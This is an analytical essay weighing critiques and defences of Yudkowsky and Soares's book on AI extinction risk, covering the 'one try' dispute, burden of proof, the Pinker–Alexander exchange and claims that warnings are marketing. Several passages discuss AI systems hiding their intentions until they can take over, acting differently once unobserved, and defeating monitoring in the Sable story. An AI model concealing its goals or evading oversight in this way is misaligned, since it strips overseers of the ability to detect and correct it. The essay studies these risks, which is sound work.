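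Authors can also tell readers where to find opposing views. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a page that accompanies a video, lists critiques by Barnett and colleagues, William MacAskill and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith next to the authors' own resources. The critiques take up three lines, and readers who follow the links get each view in the critic's own words.

### Would gradual progress give us more than one try?

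The dispute with the most rounds of replies is over whether humanity gets only one chance. Collier argues that we will get more than one if AI progress is continuous, even if it is relatively fast. Barnett and colleagues point out that there is a wide range of power between a powerless agent and one that can take over the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but couldn't wipe out humanity. AI systems will pass through this middle range, and people can find and fix problems during that time, as they did with cars and planes.

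An alignment researcher developed the objection further in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, arguing that AI systems pass human level in different skills at different times, so there won't be one moment when they become superhuman. The researcher added that AI will also make people better at defence and safety research, and that smaller accidents will come long before an AI is able to kill everyone.

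In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a "before", when AI can neither kill us all nor resist our attempts to change its goals, and an "after", when it must never try to kill us because it would succeed. Engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second, so "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test."

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, in the supplement, argues at length that tests on an AI too weak to take over show little about how it would behave if it could. Suppose you are thinking of making your colleague Bob the dictator of your country, and you test him by making him the mock dictator of your town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up, so you learn little about what he would do with an army. If you trick an AI into believing it has a chance to take over, you have tested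 only an AI stupid enough to fall for it. Researchers can learn from weak systems, but to apply the lessons to strong ones they need a theory of how minds change as they grow, and they can't test that theory in advance. Newton's mechanics passed countless tests but fails at speeds close to that of light, and one of the few warnings was a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

Soon after Collier's review, Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. Harms compared the situation to a killer asteroid detected so late that people can make only one attempt to deflect it. Everything we know about spacecraft would help, but it wouldn't give us a second attempt. He argues that experience with weaker AI is useful in the same way, but isn't experience with an AI that can take over the world. A commenter on the researcher's post wrote that continuous progress between the before and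 the after "does not change the need to generalize across them". The commenter is apparently one of the book's authors, since the researcher's answer refers to "your book".

By now the two sides were using "one try" in different senses. The critics were saying that people will have many chances to fail and learn, while the defenders were saying that there will be a first time when a failure would be fatal. Both can be true, so the question is how well lessons from the survivable failures will carry over to the fatal case.

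In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier withdrew her claim that the book depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, but maintained that its argument requires some radical discontinuity. Harms had defined the "it" of the book's title as a misaligned superintelligence that can take over the world. She replied that such a system could take over the world by definition, but that it isn't obvious every misaligned superintelligence could. The biologists she had asked doubted that even a very intelligent system could do the necessary bioengineering without many slow experiments. She expects AI to pass through a wide range of abilities at which it outperforms human experts but can't defeat humanity alone, and thinks the outcome will depend on what people do during that time.

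The alignment researcher replied that there will be many generations of Bobs, progressing from short coding tasks to the work of an intern, then a manager, and perhaps one day a real mayor. For the danger to stay hidden until the end, every generation would have to conceal its intentions perfectly while still failing at other things. If we do lose, the researcher expects it will be because we had many shots "and missed them all", rather than because we had only one.

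A commenter described how this could go wrong. If AI systems can hide reliably once they pass some level of ability, but can take over only at a much higher level, researchers could study only the systems that are bad at hiding. Those may differ in important ways from the systems that are good at it. This is a gap in the researcher's argument, but it shows only that early failures might teach us too little.

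MacAskill makes the same point about certainty in the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in response to Rob Bensinger of MIRI. Bensinger had explained that MIRI considers today's safety work insufficient rather than irrelevant. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that it is insufficient, when it includes work that researchers will do with the help of far better AI.

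Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose a safety method has worked on many generations of AI, and has a 5% chance of failing on the next if that generation resembles the earlier ones. Suppose the chance is 50% if AI systems behave differently once they are able to take over. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that they will behave differently gets:

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%

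This risk is alarming, but far from certain death. To reach a 95% risk, you would have to be about 95% sure that the systems will behave differently, even if that difference made failure certain.

By 2026, opinion had moved towards the critics. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that fewer people now expect researchers to have to get alignment right the first time, because companies have released many models in small steps. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, says, "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." This is good evidence that researchers can learn from failures now, but Yudkowsky and Soares never denied that, so it hardly counts against them. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't favour either side much, because the critics predicted early failures and Harms says he doesn't think anyone expects there to be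 no warning signs.

The speed of progress may matter more than whether it is continuous. The alignment researcher assumed that the length of the tasks AI can do would roughly quadruple each year, which would leave a fair amount of time between levels of ability. METR measured a doubling every four months, which is an eightfold increase per year. Progress can therefore be continuous and still leave people less time to learn from each generation of AI than the researcher expected.

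Better evidence would be a record of how often a safety method that worked on one model failed unexpectedly on a more capable one. A low rate over many generations would support the critics, at least within the range of abilities tested. When the researcher asked what evidence would change the authors' expectations, a sympathetic commenter in the same thread named near-zero failure rates on the safety tests that current models should be able to pass, and a complete understanding of how GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, works. The commenter said that success would shift their expectations but that neither result would probably change their overall view. Barnett and colleagues could fairly quote that as an example of what they complain about, although people rarely abandon a whole theory after one result.

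### Misreadings on both sides

Kraus describes the book more accurately than the other three critics, but misreads the distinction between "before" and "after". Kraus guesses that Yudkowsky and Soares expect machine intelligence to jump sharply at some threshold. But in the supplement, which Kraus quotes, they define the break as the point when an AI sees a realistic chance of killing everyone, and an AI could reach that point gradually.

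Collier says the authors believe the danger will come from a single superintelligence, but they write, "It doesn't have to be just one AI that gets smart enough." She also says they think studying current systems can't teach us anything, although they call researchers who try to understand the inside of today's models "heroes". In her exchange with Harms's readers, she said that Sable invents its own machine language. A commenter quoted the passage in which Sable's engineers build it to think that way. Another pointed out that Sable later develops a new way of thinking that defeats the monitoring, so the correction refutes her example but not her point that the story depends on a sudden change.

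Barnett and colleagues state the thesis well at the start, including the condition about current methods and the point that an AI would kill us as a side effect. Later they write as if the theory were that today's chatbots are secretly malicious, and say its most natural prediction is that we'd catch them plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect indifference, and they think a system that sees no realistic chance of taking over will behave differently from one that does. According to Mowshowitz, Gary Marcus made the same mistake about malice in his review. Marcus also objected that the Sable story multiplies one improbability by another. That would be fair if the AI needed every step to succeed, but Mowshowitz says Yudkowsky and Soares took care to give it backup plans.

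MIRI's side has misread people too. Bensinger wrote that MacAskill was more or less calling on governments to sit back and let superintelligence happen. MacAskill replied that he doesn't think that, and that the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable. Shlegeris asked Bensinger how he had understood MacAskill's remark that the risk of AI takeover is "enormously important". Bensinger said the line hadn't stuck out to him and admitted that he had been overconfident. He thought he should have asked MacAskill which of several possible positions he held instead of guessing.

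Shlegeris had shown Bensinger's summary to AI models, which judged it inaccurate and unfair, and he recommended this as a routine check. It takes almost no effort and would probably have caught this mistake, but it isn't reliable enough to replace asking the person being summarised. MacAskill had GPT-5 Pro summarise the book to avoid his own bias, and the summary omitted the condition about current techniques from the claim that building a superhuman AI would be predictably fatal.

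### A verdict on each step

Yudkowsky and Soares chose well among the objections that newcomers are likely to raise, but they left the most damaging one, about gradual progress, largely to the supplement. The rule for choosing objections requires an answer to this one because it weakens the claim that everyone will die, even if it leaves the risk very high. They knew of the objection, since they wrote web pages about it.

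**Fair statement.** People really do make the objections in chapter five, though Collier says all of them had been made by 2008. The authors are less fair to today's optimists, whom they compare to alchemists boasting about turning lead into gold. The comparison describes how the optimists sound but leaves out why they expect to succeed. The authors also say in the supplement that AI companies are eager to promote the theory that it's easy to make AI nice. But Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet, so at least some people in those companies don't believe it's easy.

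**Alternative forecasts.** *What if AI is developed only slowly* responds to forecasts of slow progress by saying, "Our predictions are about endpoints, not pathways." It describes a scenario in which the field stalls for six years until someone has a crucial insight, which then takes another six years to mature. It argues that AI would still keep improving, and that more and more power would go to it until some group of AI systems could take the planet's resources. This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks slow progress is safe in itself. But researchers would also have had 12 more years to work on alignment, so the condition about present understanding might no longer hold. The reply also assumes that power will pass to AI systems, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

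Yudkowsky and Soares also engage poorly with rival policies. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40% and favours taking every measure that helps a little, including slowing AI development at the critical stage. Yudkowsky and Soares can dismiss this approach only if they are nearly certain that the smaller measures would fail.

The later replies are much better than the treatment in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They separate the one-try argument from fast takeoff and explain why experience with weak systems may not carry over. But they don't justify near-certainty, so the book's conclusion should have been weaker. Collier says she would agree with a book called "If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die", and Shlegeris thinks weaker claims matter most for decisions. A weaker thesis would still support strict limits on AI development,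 but it would no longer show that everything short of a worldwide halt is pointless.

Reasonable judges could be more lenient about selection if they treat the book and the supplement as one work, or if they think a book for the public only has to show that the danger is serious. They will also disagree about who has to prove what. One commenter reversed MacAskill's question, asking why anybody should be confident that today's safety work will be sufficient. If companies must show that superintelligence is safe before they build it, Yudkowsky and Soares only need to show that nobody has done so, and they make a good case for that. But they chose to assert that everyone will die, so they have to show that today's safety work will fail.

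## Judging sceptical arguments by the same standards

Like Yudkowsky and Soares, critics have to defend whatever they claim. If they say only that the risk argument has a gap, they need to describe the argument and the gap accurately. If they say that AI won't kill everyone, they are making a forecast and need to give separate reasons for it. Critics can easily slip from one claim to the other. Marcus, for example, described a gap when he complained that nobody had explained how superintelligence leads to everyone's death, but he published the complaint under a headline denying that AI will kill all humans.

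### Who has to prove what

Many sceptics think anyone who predicts a break with history has to prove it. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, takes roughly this view in an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*. He can't rule out extinction by AI, but he puts it "right up there with aliens might land tomorrow". He calls it a made-up risk that people know from films, unlike biological warfare and nuclear war.

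People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so a new prediction deserves some suspicion. But humanity can only die out once, and demanding proof of every break with history would mean rejecting a true warning along with the false ones. In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, Freitas-Groff (2018) similarly replied to Pinker that past mistakes about the future can't justify dismissing all such worries. History doesn't set Kaplan's "real" risks apart either, since neither nuclear nor biological war has ended humanity. His better reason for separating them is that we understand how they would kill people. Also, several companies are trying to build superintelligence, whereas nobody is trying to bring aliens here.

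Sceptics also point out that humanity has survived all its technologies so far, so extinction would be a break with the past. But AI systems have improved with each generation, so Alexander treats further improvement as the default and expects anyone who predicts a halt to explain it. AI's progress is evidence about whether people will build superhuman AI, while humanity's survival is evidence about what would happen if they did. The evidence from survival is weak, because no earlier technology could outthink its makers.

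The opposing rule is that even a small chance of catastrophe requires an answer. Freitas-Groff thinks the case for worry is good enough, even if the probability is small, that a reasonable person would spend at least modest resources on the problem. That is sensible, but without some limit the rule would oblige us to answer every claim of possible catastrophe. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* describes Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes everyone who foresaw it and didn't help to build it. Anyone can claim there is a tiny chance of this happening, and acting on that claim would mean building the AI as fast as possible.

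Slowing AI down may also carry a small chance of catastrophe. A computing veteran writes in Persuasion that advanced AI could help develop a universal vaccine, deflect an asteroid or limit climate change, and that holding it back might leave us without those tools. Anyone whose argument relies on small chances has to count those that come from slowing AI as well as those that come from building it.

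The size of the chance matters less than how much of it a measure would remove. Suppose a country would accept an extra 0.1% chance of catastrophe to avoid the cost of some measure. The measure is then worth taking only if:

reduction in P(catastrophe) > 0.1 percentage points

A sceptic who puts the whole risk at 0.05% can reject the measure without studying it, because even removing all of that risk would fall short of the 0.1-point threshold. Someone who puts the risk at 10% still has to show that the measure would remove at least a hundredth of it. If a cheaper measure has a threshold of 0.01 points, even the sceptic should be interested if it would remove a fifth of the risk. Sceptics who take part in a policy debate therefore need to say roughly how low they think the risk is, because a phrase like Kaplan's "fairly low" could mean a risk above or below the relevant threshold.

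A small chance is therefore reason enough for a serious critic to read the argument and say where it fails. It isn't enough to win a policy dispute, and it doesn't justify restricting people's freedom if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about what governments owe the people they restrict.

### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker on X to a public debate, saying that Pinker had done enough calling people like him paranoid and preposterous. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He wrote that they reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs. He set out his arguments in writing instead and invited a reply. He was still engaging with Alexander, since a written exchange lets each man quote the other and lets readers check what was said. Alexander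 agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth and admitted that he had proposed one for other reasons.

Pinker complains that people who predict doom treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" and extrapolate it from animals to dull humans, smart humans and finally an omniscient superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

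Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that AI will at some point overtake people. He cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in AI systems' scores on a benchmark, whether it tests grammar, trivia or programming. He also recalls a 2017 spoof paper which argued that machines can never be larger than humans because size is not a single quantity, since a snake is long but low. He uses it to show that a word can be vague at the margins and still support clear comparisons, such as that a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

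This is a good answer to the claim that we can't rank minds at all, and better than the AI Futures Project's comparison of Mozart with a tree shrew, because it comes with measurements. But the measurements do little to answer Pinker's point about experiments, because they come from tests that an AI can take at a computer. A system could beat every biologist on such tests and still have to wait weeks for a culture to grow. Alexander doesn't need to answer Pinker's point to show that AI will become smarter than us, only to show that a smarter AI could defeat us. Soares and Xing also had trouble with that second step.

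Pinker's objection about omniscience is unfair. Grace's outline requires only systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and Alexander's argument requires no more than that. Unless Pinker can name somebody who expects omniscience, he is attacking a hollow man. The essay in Persuasion has a related weakness, because it objects that almost every process of improvement eventually stops, and Alexander already accepts that AI progress will level off. He says we have no good reason to think it will stop just below human level, and a limit well above that level wouldn't make anyone safe.

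Alexander also uses Pinker's record against him. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that in 2022 Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Later models stopped making many of those blunders. Alexander says that Pinker seems to have thought at every stage that AI would get no smarter, but the evidence he gives from 2023 is Pinker's remark "I doubt it will improve exponentially", which is compatible with expecting steady improvement. Pinker has since conceded part of the point. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *哈佛大学心理学家* that he admits in his letter that he underestimated how capable language models would become and didn't expect AI companies to release products so recklessly.

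IT之家 also reports Pinker's charge that scenarios such as the paperclip maximiser rest on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. In that scenario, an AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including our bodies, into raw material. Pinker has made this charge for years, and readers of his 2022 debate with Aaronson complained about his phrase "an alpha-male lust for domination". They rightly thought he had missed the point, known as instrumental convergence, that most goals give a system some reason to seek control. As Singal notes, people who fear AI often cite the paperclip story because it involves no malice.

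Pinker's charge would be harder to answer if he made it more carefully, by arguing that nobody needs to build a system that pursues one goal without limit, and that ordinary systems with many modest goals have little reason to seize everything. Grace raised doubts of this kind in 2022. They challenge the step from "has goals" to "wants control", while showing that an AI needn't be power-hungry by temperament does not.

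### Dates, quotations and tone

Pinker (2026) continued the exchange on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He begins by quoting the passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. He writes that Alexander has given no dates for human extinction, but that the authors' most likely year was 2027, then about six weeks away. This is a mistake, because the quoted passage is set in mid-2030, and 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence. Pinker does add that the authors' medians were later, but his readers could still think that Alexander expected the world to end within 13 months.

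He puts the passage next to Alexander's estimates, from two different posts, that AI has between a one-in-five and a one-in-three chance of wiping out humanity. Those estimates cover every way it could happen, so they would hardly need to change even if the drone story is absurd.

Pinker's critics have faulted his use of sources before. In 2019, the philosopher Émile Torres claimed in Salon that several quotations in Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* misrepresented the people quoted, and contacted some of them to check. A defender, in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), was unimpressed because the alleged errors were mainly misrepresentations of this kind. But misrepresenting people is a serious fault in a critic, and asking them is the right way to check. If Torres was correct, Pinker owed those people a correction, but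 the misrepresentations wouldn't show that he was wrong about AI.

Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. According to IT之家, Pinker worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. He wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control, and thinks talk of doom does nothing to achieve this. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI development. In Robbins's (2026) satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Rand tells them they agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. They still disagree about whether engineers need more time than companies will give them.

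Pinker's claim about talk of doom concerns its effects, so it could be true even if Alexander's numbers are right. Recent events count somewhat against Pinker's claim. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* lists what followed Coxon's resignation, including calls for federal regulation and a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for companies to slow down together. But Amodei's stated reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and the prospect of self-improving AI, so the alarm may have had less influence than the order of events suggests.

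Alexander's tone is harder to defend. He called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable and imagined making him squirm on a stage. Yet Stafforini's *Steven Pinker* reproduces Alexander's earlier advice to readers who had lost respect for Pinker over AI. He told them that respect wasn't the issue, because Pinker was a "black box" that sometimes produced arguments, and their job was to evaluate the arguments. Alexander could reply that he is now complaining about something else. He accuses Pinker of endorsing claims that people fear AI because they are male or lead unconventional lives. If Pinker did so, that was a poor substitute for an argument, and it has no bearing on whether intelligence is a single quantity.

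### Are the warnings marketing?

In a September 2026 essay for Zeteo, the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx is sceptical of what "some in the tech industry want us to believe" about extinction. Marx advises readers to treat the industry's warnings with caution instead of assuming it is the most trustworthy narrator. The Defector columnist goes further, noting that most employees who predict doom carry on working, and argues that they want everyone to accept AI as inevitable, so that people argue about how to build it and stop asking whether to. The columnist suggests cynical marketing and vanity as reasons, but allows that the employees may believe what they say.

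Motive matters to the extent that we are relying on someone's word. A warning is evidence of danger if the speaker would be more likely to give it when the danger is real:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if danger is real) ÷ P(warning if it isn't)

In an invented example, a reader starts with a 5% estimate that the danger is serious. A company that profits from alarm would issue a warning with a probability of 80% if the danger were serious and 60% if it weren't, so its warning raises the estimate to only 6.6%. A researcher with nothing to gain would issue one with a probability of 60% if the danger were serious and 10% if it weren't, so the researcher's warning would raise the same 5% estimate to 24%. If the company would have issued its warning either way, the estimate stays at 5%.

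A motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it can't lower the estimate of the danger below what it was before the warning. A critic who argues that the danger is unlikely needs other evidence. The Defector columnist observes that "Autocorrect" will not exterminate humanity. That is true of present chatbots, but Coxon was talking about the systems companies are racing to build.

There is also a good deal of evidence against the marketing theory. Big Technology points out that the warnings would be terrible marketing, because they could lead politicians to halt data centre construction and could damage OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned stock-market listings. This weakens the theory but doesn't refute it, since companies can misjudge their interests, and a rule that is expensive for everyone can still help large companies by keeping small ones out. Big Technology adds that whistleblowers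 can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups. A company and its departing employees may have opposite interests, so a critic has to say whose motive supposedly explains the warning.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives better evidence. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, over half thought there was at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Amodei discussed the danger at length in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Alexander overstates one case by saying that Geoffrey Hinton was not affiliated with a major AI company, since Hinton was leaving Google at the time. Even so, the marketing theory explains few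 of these cases, although the people involved could be sincere and still be wrong.

Coxon's interests are relevant when he reports what his former colleagues believe, because readers depend on his honesty. But Grace's outline doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, so a critic who answers it by describing who profits from it hasn't addressed its argument.

### When the objection is to the framing

Ball writes in Prospect that the real counter-argument "is not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". In his view, the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who says we need many kinds of expertise to counter the power AI companies are gathering. He thinks reporters who greet insiders with awe treat the insiders' critics as a token sceptical voice.

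This is a fair criticism of news coverage. The choice of whom to interview affects which dangers the public hears about and which laws seem natural, and a government that heard only from AI companies would probably write poor rules. It could also affect the probabilities indirectly, if the missing experts know something that makes a takeover less likely, but then the critic has to say what that is. An oil company could not refute a climate model's forecast of warming just by complaining about who counts as an expert.

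Ball does offer substantive objections. He argues that artificial general intelligence is an arbitrary bundle of abilities, chosen because companies can measure and sell them, and that it leaves out empathy and emotional intelligence. He also notes that some of AI's real successes, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, come from specialised systems. The first objection is a good reason not to call an AI with these abilities humanlike, but it is weaker against the risk argument, because an AI could be dangerous with commercially useful abilities and no empathy. The second would be stronger if AI companies were building only specialised systems.

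### Turning an objection around

A reader can check for an uneven standard by stating an objection without mentioning AI risk and then applying it to a forecast the critic favours. If the critic rejects the objection there, the standard is uneven unless the two cases differ in a relevant way, as they sometimes do.

Pinker wrote in 2023, in remarks that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces, that people who fear AI add "one dubious assumption after another" to a chain of abstract reasoning. His own hope for safety engineering can be written as a chain too. Engineers must notice dangerous behaviour, their company must act on it, inspectors must be able to check, competitors must do the same, and the repair must still work on the next model. If each of these is 90% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five hold is:

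0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

Pinker could reply that safeguards back one another up, so not all of them have to work. That would be a relevant difference, but those who fear AI can say that disaster could happen in many ways and any one of them would be enough. Counting assumptions does little to settle the dispute until both sides say which are necessary and which have substitutes.

Robbins quotes Pinker's description of Alexander's estimates as "moods with decimal points". Pinker doesn't reject all probabilities for one-off events, since he compares Alexander's figures with a betting market's odds that Marco Rubio will be the Republican presidential candidate in 2028. He can point out that we will know about Rubio within two years, and he says in his first letter that he values bets on predictions people can verify. It's reasonable to trust a number less if nobody will ever check it against the outcome.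 But the belief that extinction is very unlikely is just as hard to check, and stating it without a number doesn't make it better founded. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* advises dismissing long-range forecasts that people hold with low confidence, but the same standard would also dismiss a hesitant forecast that all will be well.

The Persuasion essay fails the test more clearly. Its author compares intelligence to beauty or virtue, calls comparing machines with people a fool's errand, and finds it "preposterous" that an AI would decide to exterminate us. The author then invites readers to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and notice how much more plausible it sounds. But no AI has saved humanity from anything yet, so that forecast also predicts a break with history. The author could fairly reply that designing a vaccine takes only a specialised skill, but designing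 a virus takes a similar one, as the essay acknowledges. Which forecast is more plausible then depends on whether defenders can move faster than attackers, and we can't judge that from how the two phrases sound.

People who warn about AI also fail the test. Alexander, in the post where he denies that the warnings are a corporate plot, mentions in brackets that Yann LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company "and says he isn't worried". If readers should judge Amodei's warnings on their merits, they should do the same with LeCun's reassurance. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, complains that opponents have turned to personal attacks on anyone connected with AI safety, and attributes this to a strategy of polarising the public, which is also a claim about motives. Alexander holds Pinker's failed predictions against him, just as Pinker's side holds centuries of failed prophecies against Alexander's side.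 Both records are fair evidence about how far to trust a forecaster, but they don't show where AI progress will stop or what will happen if it doesn't.
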